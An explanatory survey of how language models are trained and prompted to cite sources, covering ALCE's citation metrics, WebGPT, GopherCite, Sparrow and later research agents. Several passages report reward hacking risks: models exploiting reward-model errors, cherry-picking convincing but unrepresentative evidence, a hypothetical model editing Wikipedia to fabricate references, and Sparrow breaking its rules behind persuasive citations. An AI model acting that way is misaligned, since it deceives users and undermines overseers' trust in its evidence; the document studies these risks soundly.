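# Training and prompting language models to cite and attribute their claims

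## What does it mean for a language model to cite a claim?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of earlier writing. Its answers can be fluent but wrong, and researchers call invented content of this kind hallucination. One response, which the search assistants Bing Chat and Perplexity had adopted by 2023, is to have the model cite sources so that readers can check its claims against them. Research on the subject grew quickly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) surveyed 134 papers, of which 28 date from 2023 and 96 from 2024.

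### The task

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal description of the task. It introduced ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers). A system receives a question and a collection of text cut into passages, which in ALCE are 100 words long. It must return an answer made of statements, each with a list of citations to passages. A statement is normally one sentence, with at most three citations. For example, a good answer to the question of when the United States broke away from England includes the declaration of independence on July 2, 1776, with two citations, and the Treaty of Paris of September 3, 1783, with a third.

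No model can read the whole collection for every question, since ALCE's Wikipedia corpus alone has 21 million passages. Instead, a separate search program, the retriever, picks the passages most likely to be relevant and places them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. This step is called retrieval, and combining it with text generation is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some retrievers match words, while others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Retrieval limits every later step. On one of ALCE's question sets, for example, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers that a full response needed.

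### Support, truth and reliance

A passage supports a statement if a reader could conclude the statement from the passage alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by putting "According to P" in front of the statement, where P is the passage, and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. In the paper's example, a paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album *Wonderwall Music* was released in November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, because the reader can work out his age from the two dates.

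Even such easy material raises two complications. First, a system may write only "he was 25 years old" in a conversation, which nobody can check without knowing which person and time it refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have annotators judge a version with those details filled in. Second, readers have different background knowledge. A text that lists the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for someone who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

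Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test, because a source can be mistaken. A source can also be joking. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite, an early system that backs its answers with verbatim quotes, answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This is partly because the system must quote a source, and few pages state that energy drinks don't give people wings, so it has little to quote in support of the true answer.

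A model can cite a source that supports a true statement without having relied on that source. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage containing exactly that sentence. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then matched it to a passage that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, but the citation is faithful only in the first, where it points to the source the model actually relied on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization and formally defines a faithful citation by three conditions: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The third condition is the hardest to test because the finished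 answer doesn't show whether it was met.

Whether an answer came from the cited document hardly matters to a reader who wants to check one fact. It matters more in law or medicine, where the documents are difficult and a user may want assurance that the answer came from them and not from the model's prior leanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) draws a related distinction between corroborative sources, which support an output, and contributive sources, which are training texts that influenced it. Researchers studying each kind had called it simply "attribution". A contributive source need not corroborate anything, since methods that trace influence sometimes flag training texts unrelated to the subject of the answer.

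### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE's two citation scores measure whether the cited text supports the claim, not whether the claim is true or whether the model relied on that text to produce it. Both scores depend on an entailment checker, a model that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the checker outputs 1 when given all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise it scores 0.

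Citation precision is the share of citations that are not "irrelevant" and whose statement has a recall of 1. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement alone and the statement's other cited passages support it without that passage. Gao and colleagues chose this rule instead of requiring the smallest sufficient set of citations because human writers often cite a second source to strengthen a point. A redundant passage therefore does not lower precision if it could support the statement alone.

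Take an answer of four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Passages cited | What the passages do | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Passage 1 suffices; passage 2 adds nothing | 1 | Passage 1: 1; passage 2: 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | They support the sentence only together | 1 | Passage 3: 1; passage 5: 1 |
| 3 | none | – | 0 | – |
| 4 | 4 | Passage 4 does not support the sentence | 0 | Passage 4: 0 |

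Recall is 2 of 4, or 0.5, and precision is 3 of 5, or 0.6. Passages 3 and 5 both count toward precision, although neither suffices alone, because removing either leaves the sentence without support. Sentence 3 lowers recall but does not affect precision, so a system that cites rarely but accurately can have high precision and poor recall. Many papers combine the two scores in citation F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 0.55 here.

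Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's checker cannot detect partial support, because it gives only a yes or a no. If passage 2 confirmed half of sentence 1, it would still count as irrelevant. This limitation shows in the comparison with human judges, who agreed with the automatic verdict on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. When the checker flagged a citation as irrelevant, the judges agreed only about two thirds of the time.

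A system can also get high citation scores without answering the question. When Gao and colleagues copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result, citation recall and precision both reached 98.7%. But the share of correct short answers was only 18.9%, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

The reliability of an automatic checker depends on the text it checks. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. Given one supported and one unsupported statement, a general entailment model ranked the supported one higher 90% of the time on a set of short factual claims. On a set of long answers it did so only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while BERTScore, which only measures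 how similar two texts are, reached 91%. No scorer stayed near the top on every set. A general language model used as a judge avoided such large drops, but it cost about a hundred times as much and its verdicts can change from run to run. The study did not test ALCE's own checker, and it examined verdicts on single statements, not rankings of whole systems. Comparisons between systems scored by the same checker may therefore be more reliable than the absolute scores. Still, a citation score on a new kind of text means little until someone has compared the checker with human judgements on that kind of text.

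### The question sets

ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three older collections.

ASQA consists of factual questions with more than one right answer. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of who ruled France in 1830, when a revolution replaced one ruler with another. A good response covers every reading of the question in one connected paragraph. The human-written responses are about 65 words long. The full collection has 6,316 questions. ALCE measures correctness by checking whether the response contains the known short answers.

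The questions in *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) have lists as answers, such as the players whom the Brooklyn Nets drafted. Each question has at least five answers, and 13 on average, spread over many Wikipedia passages. Each item in the list counts as a statement and needs its own citation.

ELI5 is the most open-ended of the three datasets. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) gathered 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask questions such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. These questions have no short answer to look for, so ALCE has a model extract three claims from the human answer and checks whether the new answer contains them. Wikipedia does not cover such varied subjects, so ALCE uses 899 million passages from a filtered copy of the web.

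*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LongBench-Cite, which tests how models answer questions about a long text the user already has. The whole text goes into the prompt, so there is no retrieval. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese, including 50 real user queries. Some questions are about single documents or groups of documents, and others ask for summaries of government reports. Every sentence of the text is numbered, and the model cites a sentence or a run of sentences.

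The grading also differs from ALCE's. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives each cited statement a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. An uncited sentence still scores 1 if the judge decides that it only introduces, links or sums up other sentences. For precision, a citation only has to support the statement partially. The benchmark also reports the average length of the cited text, because a system could earn a high score by citing the entire document every time. GPT-4o's own citations averaged 220 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about six sentences each.

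These choices can change a score substantially. In the four-sentence answer above, suppose passage 2 confirms half of sentence 1, passages 3 and 5 each confirm half of sentence 2, sentence 3 is only a transition, and passage 4 confirms half of sentence 4. ALCE's F1 stays at 0.55. Under LongBench-Cite's rules, recall is 3.5 of 4, precision is 5 of 5, and F1 is 0.93, so scores from the two benchmarks do not belong in one ranking.

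### How a model acquires the skill

The easiest way to get a language model to cite its claims is to prompt it with an instruction to cite and perhaps a few worked examples. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on example answers, here ones with good citations, so that it learns to produce similar ones. A reward model is a second model, trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, that scores new answers. In reinforcement learning, the first model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Preference optimisation usually trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability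 of the better answer and lowering that of the worse one.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training of the model that writes them. Menick and colleagues drew up to 64 answers and ranked them with a reward model, while Gao and colleagues drew four and kept the one with the best citation recall. Selecting answers by a score also inflates that score. On ASQA, this selection raised recall by 8.6 points according to the automatic checker, but by 4.6 according to human judges.

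### The choices a designer faces

A designer has to decide at what stage the system produces citations. The system can select its evidence first and write only from that, write each statement and its citation together, or draft the whole answer and then look for sources. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts the early systems into those that retrieve before answering, those that search after answering, and those that cite from the model's memory alone.

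Schreieder and colleagues divide approaches more finely, by when the evidence enters. Among 126 approaches that draw on outside text, 58% retrieve it before the model writes and 18% search for it afterward. In another 20%, the user supplies the evidence in the prompt, and in 4%, the model decides while answering whether to search. A further 25 approaches rely on what the model learned in training. Citations may be added later than the evidence, since a system can retrieve first, write, and attach its citations last. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation from a separate search after writing cannot be faithful, meaning that it cannot reflect how the model reached its answer, however well the passage supports that answer.

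The designer also decides what a citation points to. In the survey, 43% of papers cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs. Only 12% cite sentences and 2% single tokens, though these finer units are becoming more common. Smaller units leave the reader less text to search, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that they can make the citations worse. They gave four models the English questions of LongBench-Cite with the text cut into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text. Citation F1 was lowest with the smallest blocks and in most cases peaked at four to eight sentences. The best block size scored 2 to 97% higher than one-sentence blocks, with a median of 40%, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. Their explanation is that a single sentence often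 lacks the context needed to understand it, such as who "he" refers to.

This result applies only to claims whose evidence runs over several sentences. Wang and colleagues excluded statements that cited just one sentence from the main comparison, because larger blocks have no equivalent. The exclusion matters in practice because these are the statements for which a sentence-level citation is most convenient for a reader. They also found that block size can change which model scores highest. With two-sentence blocks and 16 to 31 sentences cited in total, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored a 70-billion-parameter model, 0.536 to 0.398, but with four-sentence blocks the larger model scored higher.

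The remaining decision is whether to rely on prompting or training. Prompting appears in 78% of the surveyed papers and training in 45%, and many use both. In the 2025 preprint of the survey, Schreieder and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning in 42% of papers and reinforcement learning in 7%. Their literature search ended in February 2025, so these shares exclude most of the recent work on automatic rewards.

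## How were models first trained to cite from human feedback?

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early attempts to train a language model to cite by having people rate its answers. Both teams faced the problem that raters often can't tell whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is accurate. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued in *WebGPT* that checking an arbitrary claim takes difficult, subjective research, while checking it against a source is easier and leaves raters less to disagree about, so they made the model collect references as it worked. Menick and colleagues gave much the same reason for GopherCite, and used short quotes instead of links to whole pages so that raters could check answers faster. The citations were meant primarily to produce better ratings for training, though readers could use them too.

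### Finding the evidence

Nakano and colleagues created WebGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page, and its past actions. It replied with one command: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote, or stop. Each step began with a fresh prompt, so the model had no memory beyond the summary.

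The citations came from the Quote command. The model wrote out a piece of text, and if that text appeared on the current page, the browser stored it as an extract with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the extracts. If there was at least one extract, the model then received the question and the extracts, without the rest of the pages, and wrote an answer with numbered citations. For example, for a question about why some words count as "bad", the model collected five extracts from three websites. Its answer cited only two of the extracts, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page, and followed their wording closely.

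Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, so Nakano and colleagues removed all search results from Reddit and Quora to stop the model from copying existing answers. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

GopherCite did much less searching than WebGPT and passed the user's question to Google unchanged. It then gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, long passages from the results, up to about 4,000 tokens at a time, whereas WebGPT's final prompt held only the short extracts WebGPT had selected. GopherCite wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page as one string, under a constraint that kept the quote verbatim.

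WebGPT collected its extracts before writing its answer, whereas GopherCite wrote the claim first and then picked a quote to support it, although it had the source pages in its prompt throughout. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't guarantee that the quote reflects why the model made the claim. WebGPT's order looks better, but the model could still cite extracts to justify an answer it reached for other reasons.

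### What people demonstrated and rated

GPT-3 had not learned the browser's commands, so Nakano and colleagues first needed examples of people using it. Contractors worked in a graphical version of the browser and produced 6,209 demonstrations, each a full record of searching, quoting and answering. They also made 21,548 comparisons, each time reading two of the model's answers to the same question, with references, and choosing the better one. Over 90% of the questions in both sets came from ELI5. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data.

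Contractors rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several scales before giving an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge, and the instructions did not require contractors to look anything up. Their overall verdict was supposed to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it addressed the core question. Citation errors came fourth, together with coherence.

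Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict in training. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the more detailed ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. WebGPT's training signal was therefore a single judgement that mixed support with usefulness and style. This judgement was also noisy, since two contractors comparing the same answers agreed 73% of the time.

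Menick and colleagues avoided paying people to write demonstrations by prompting Gopher with a few worked examples. Gopher generated tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and contractors judged which were good, leaving about 5,000 examples for the first round of fine-tuning. People then rated new answers from the improved model, and the team used those ratings to train the next version. They ran this cycle four times with short factual questions and twice more with ELI5.

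GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported before saying which of a pair they preferred. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation. It was supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater needed any further information or knew the answer was false. Menick and colleagues used only raters who had agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of a test set.

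### From ratings to a trained model

Nakano and colleagues used four methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, which they call behaviour cloning because the model imitates each command the person gave. The second was to train a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, set so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

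P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and when one scores a point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time.

The other two methods use this score. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes only after the model has browsed and answered, so it applies to the searches and quotes as well as to the wording. A penalty for differing too much from the imitation model discourages the trained model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. After each browsing session, Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 more answers from the same extracts, which roughly halved the number of sessions needed for training. The fourth method, best-of-n sampling, generates 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

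Menick and colleagues fine-tuned GopherCite for only 60 steps, with 128 examples in each. They wanted the model to learn the format for quoting but otherwise stay as close as possible to the original Gopher, including in the variety of its answers. After this training, it produced exact quotes about 75% of the time even without the constraint.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. It learned to predict which answer raters preferred and whether they had found each answer both plausible and supported, so the training signal included a separate measure of support, unlike in WebGPT. But the reward model received only the quote, not the page around it, to match what the raters saw. If the next paragraph of the page retracted the quote's claim, neither the raters nor the reward model could detect it. The fine-tuned model was then trained with reinforcement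 learning, again with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

### How good were the answers?

WebGPT's best version used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and best-of-64 sampling. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitates people to outperform those people, although it might do so by making fewer mistakes.

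Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. The researchers trusted this result less because the contractors had no references to check, and because people who post on ELI5 want a simple, original explanation, which WebGPT had not been trained to give.

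Both results measure overall preference, not how often WebGPT's citations supported its claims. GopherCite's main results do measure support, but only for each answer as a whole. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| How the answer was produced | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
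| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Natural Questions is a collection of factual questions for which people have marked the answers in Wikipedia. The raters found 83.5% of those answers plausible and supported, with the Wikipedia paragraph as evidence, so the best version of GopherCite came close to the human standard. However, GopherCite had more evidence to choose from because it could quote from the whole web.

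The gains are large, but the test sets are small, with 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. The 90% margins of error are about 6 to 8 points either way. Menick and colleagues also compared several values of n and reported results for the best ones, which may inflate the results a little. They kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which makes it more likely that a supporting page exists.

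Fine-tuning alone achieved little on ELI5. The fine-tuned model's first answers scored 36.4%, below the 42.1% of a baseline in which Gopher answered from a prompt and a text-matching program then looked for the most similar sentences in the source. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, which could choose among eight attempts. Even so, the 60 steps of fine-tuning seem mainly to have taught the model the format, and most of the improvement in support came from the reward model.

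GopherCite did less well on preference. Raters preferred its answers to the Natural Questions reference answers 49.5% of the time, and to Reddit answers with links 42.9% of the time. The second figure isn't directly comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because the questions and raters differed and Reddit answers with links are better than average. Raters also often chose answers for their structure, and GopherCite's answers tended to be shorter.

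### Why best-of-n sampling often beat reinforcement learning

In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement learning model to one from the imitation model only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than just choosing the best of several answers.

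Matching the effect of choosing among 64 answers would have taken more than 300,000 demonstrations, as roughly estimated from the reward model's scores. A 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward model's scale, while doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13. If that trend had continued, gaining 0.75 points would have taken nearly six doublings.

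GopherCite also did better by choosing among 64 answers from the fine-tuned model than by taking one answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The difference was 19 points on Natural Questions and 12 points on ELI5. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning helped when combined with selection. On Natural Questions, the result was 74.8% with reinforcement learning and 80.0% without it, a difference within the margins of error. On ELI5, the model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned model for every number of candidate answers.

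Both teams offered explanations, mostly as hypotheses. The simplest is that best-of-64 uses far more computation per question. In WebGPT's case, the extra attempts also reach more websites, which helps because nobody can know whether a page will be useful before opening it. The reward model scores the attempts afterwards, when what each one found is known.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to errors in the reward model, because it keeps changing the model to score higher, even where the reward model is wrong. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the unchanged model would have written anyway. WebGPT's reward model was also trained mainly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the different answers that reinforcement learning produced.

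Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, so sampling many of them helps less, which may be why the two methods combined so poorly. On Natural Questions, GopherCite's combination also suffered because Menick and colleagues had used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions during reinforcement learning.

This ranking reflects the models and tools of 2021 and 2022. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* attributes the later success of reinforcement learning to more mature tools, stronger base models from about 2024, and mathematics and programming tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Citation tasks are only partly like this, because whether a passage supports a sentence is often a matter of degree.

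### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also used GopherCite's reward model to decide when the system should decline to answer. If the highest-scoring answer to a question fell below a minimum score, the system replied "I don't know". When they set the minimum so that the system attempted 70% of questions, the share of attempted questions that received plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5.

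The first of these exceeds the 83.5% for the human-marked answers, but those answers covered every question, including the hard ones that GopherCite could now skip. The samples are also small, since 70% of the ELI5 set is only about 85 questions. Menick and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the probability the model gave them, but this identified weak answers less well than the reward model did.

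An operator can adjust the threshold to suit the application, for instance by raising it where an unsupported answer would do more harm than no answer. In some of WebGPT's demonstrations, people avoided the question, and the model could learn to do the same, but it had no setting to control how often.

### Supported but untrue

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers plausible and supported, but 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative. For the second rating, raters saw lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotes. Like the "wings" answer about Red Bull, another false answer was rated as supported. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

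The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. The rating instructions mentioned truth, but the training data had not included advertising slogans or fiction, so the problem had not come up before. Menick and colleagues thought deliberately collecting such cases could reduce the problem.

Without search or quotes, the original Gopher scored 21.2% on the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, almost the same as GopherCite. GopherCite gave more informative answers than Gopher (96.9% compared with 82.2%) but fewer truthful ones (22.4% compared with 31.0%). TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and GopherCite nearly always gave an answer in this test.

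WebGPT did considerably better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering of search results and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever Google returned without checking the source, which probably explains part of the gap, although the base models and the raters also differed. WebGPT still sometimes relied on unreliable pages. Asked about dreams and wishes, it stated that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

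### Convincing evidence and fair evidence

Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Raters see only the references the model selects, so a model that quotes the one study supporting a claim and omits five against it will score as well as a model whose claim is sound.

WebGPT's developers saw an early sign of cherry-picking in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. To test this tendency, they took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the affirming question asked why the government had faked it. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion. The models also rejected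 the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the largest model rejected them most often. The training method directly creates an incentive to cherry-pick, but this experiment is only weak evidence that WebGPT had learned to do it.

A model with more freedom on the web could create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues gave the example of editing Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and expected that reinforcement learning would strengthen this behaviour if a model happened to try it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so it could not edit pages.

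GopherCite's format had the further limitation that each answer came with a single quote. Menick and colleagues listed several kinds of claim that this cannot properly support:

- A conclusion that depends on two separate sources, or on an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.
- A negative claim, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require going through the occupations of all of them.
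- A statistical claim, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". Nobody may ever have written this down, even though it follows from the articles.
- A contested claim, where one quote can make a single view look like settled fact.

WebGPT's multiple extracts help with claims that need several pieces of evidence, but much less with negative or statistical claims. A list of approved sources would not solve the problem either, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every subject. Both teams suggested debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. If it can't find a president who worked on AI, that is some evidence that none did, but statistical claims would need something stronger.

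Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations could make readers trust WebGPT too much. It made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People already tend to rely too much on automated advice, so they might not check a cited answer carefully enough. Neither the WebGPT nor the GopherCite experiments measured this effect.

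### Sparrow and the decision when to cite

GopherCite was built to answer single questions, but much of a conversation needs no evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) adapted GopherCite's method to a chatbot called Sparrow, which used DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, a quarter the size of Gopher.

To teach Sparrow when to cite, Glaese and colleagues showed raters four possible replies at each turn. Two had no evidence. For the other two, the model had written a search query and read a web page fragment of up to about 500 characters. By choosing a reply, the rater also indicated whether evidence was worth having. In use, Sparrow generated eight candidates, four with evidence and four without, and used the reward models to pick one.

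On a test that mixed factual questions with small talk, Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' judgment about 90% of the time. In 7% of cases, the raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of these they decided after seeing the reply that it didn't need any.

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. As with GopherCite, choosing the best of several replies helped more than reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reached 57% with one reply and 76% with the best of eight, while the model with only a prompt reached 71% with the best of eight.

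The 78% figure excludes replies that lacked evidence when they should have had it. Sparrow showed evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary, so about 66% of those turns received a supported reply. By the same calculation, the fine-tuned model with best-of-eight sampling reaches about 69%, because it showed evidence more often. The difference is too small to rank the two, but reinforcement learning no longer shows an advantage on this measure.

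Glaese and colleagues also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on GopherCite's ELI5 questions, making Sparrow search every time. Raters preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time and found 54% of them plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's. The same version of GopherCite had scored 67% on these questions in the original study, with the same rating procedure, so these percentages can shift by 8 points between rounds of rating.

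People who had talked to Sparrow called it trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for a version of Chinchilla that had only a prompt and no search. Some of the researchers then checked the factual claims in 100 conversations with each system and rated 63% of Sparrow's replies true, compared with 44% of Chinchilla's. Trust and accuracy were both higher for Sparrow, by similar amounts, but these averages don't show whether people trusted it less in the conversations where it was wrong.

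Evidence sometimes made bad replies more persuasive. Glaese and colleagues had also trained Sparrow to follow rules, such as giving no medical advice and avoiding stereotypes. They found that it often broke these rules while using convincing search results to support its replies. They suggest this is one reason training did little to reduce violations of some rules.

### What laboratories have disclosed since

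By 2025, AI labs were again using reinforcement learning to train models that search the web, on a much larger scale than before. They have published far less about this training than OpenAI and DeepMind did about WebGPT and GopherCite.

OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while more open-ended ones had a rubric listing what a good response should do. Another language model graded the responses. In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI promises "clear citations" with every output, and the system card lists links to sources as a safeguard against hallucination. But OpenAI does not say whether the rubrics covered citations.

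That omission matters because a grader that already has the correct answer doesn't need references to judge a response. WebGPT's human raters did, so a model with poor references tended to lose the comparison. Unless the rubric mentions citations, a model can now get full reward for a correct answer that cites the wrong page. OpenAI's own hallucination test has the same gap. Deep research answered 86% of a set of questions about people correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, but these scores don't show whether the linked pages supported the answers.

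Google has also said little. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) write in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that Google trained its research agent to reduce hallucinations and produce better reports, and scaled up reinforcement learning for multi-step searches. They present detailed citations as a feature for developers and don't mention them as a goal of training. On its *Deep Research* product page, Google describes training Gemini models to break a problem into parts and carry out the research.

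Perplexity has been more explicit about citations. In a post reproduced by the news site traeai, the company credits combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with improving "citation quality", search and efficiency. PulseAugur's summary, *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, describes a reward based on correctness and user preference, designed to keep the model from learning to give plausible but wrong answers. This addresses a weakness of the early systems, in which an answer could win on preference alone. It is still unclear how much of the reward, if any, depends on whether the cited page supports the sentence.

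Citations can be graded. Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark on which the company's own research system came first, uses a rubric to score citation quality, accuracy and completeness. The reward used to train DR Tulu, an openly released research model, is also public.

Anthropic has said more about how its research system is organised than about how it trained the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a lead agent sends out several others to search at the same time, and that a separate agent handles the citations. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), which condenses Anthropic's own account, explains that the company evaluated the results with a judge model that scored citation accuracy and source quality, among other things. The judge made it practical to score hundreds of outputs,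 whereas a person had needed about ten minutes for each of WebGPT's comparisons.

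## How well do models cite when they are only instructed to?

WebGPT and GopherCite needed tens of thousands of human judgements before they cited well. By 2023, chat models followed instructions closely enough that researchers could just ask for citations. Gao and colleagues used ALCE to test how well this worked, mostly with ChatGPT. The models of 2023 and 2024 are obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments still show which parts of a prompt made a difference.

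### What the prompt contains

ALCE's standard prompt starts with an instruction to write an accurate, engaging and concise answer using only the search results, some of which may be irrelevant. The model must cite a source for every factual claim by putting the passage's number in square brackets. Each sentence must have one to three citations. If several passages support a sentence, the model should cite only as many as are needed to support it.

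The prompt then gives two worked examples, each with a question, passages and a well-cited answer. After these, it gives the new question and its own passages, which are numbered and titled. The ChatGPT version used in most of the experiments could process about 4,000 tokens at a time, which left room for five passages.

ChatGPT cited fairly well from a bare instruction when Gao and colleagues tested it on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions. A one-sentence instruction to write a high-quality answer and cite properly gave a citation recall of 69.6, compared with 73.6 for the full instruction, and precision hardly changed. Recall was 69.3 with no worked examples and 74.6 with one, and a second example added nothing. Repeated runs of the standard prompt typically differed by about one point, so both gains are probably real, but neither is large.

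Earlier training mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. The original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, reached a recall of only 10.6. It copied facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. Vicuna, a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions, reached 51.1 with the same short prompt.

### Full passages, summaries and searches

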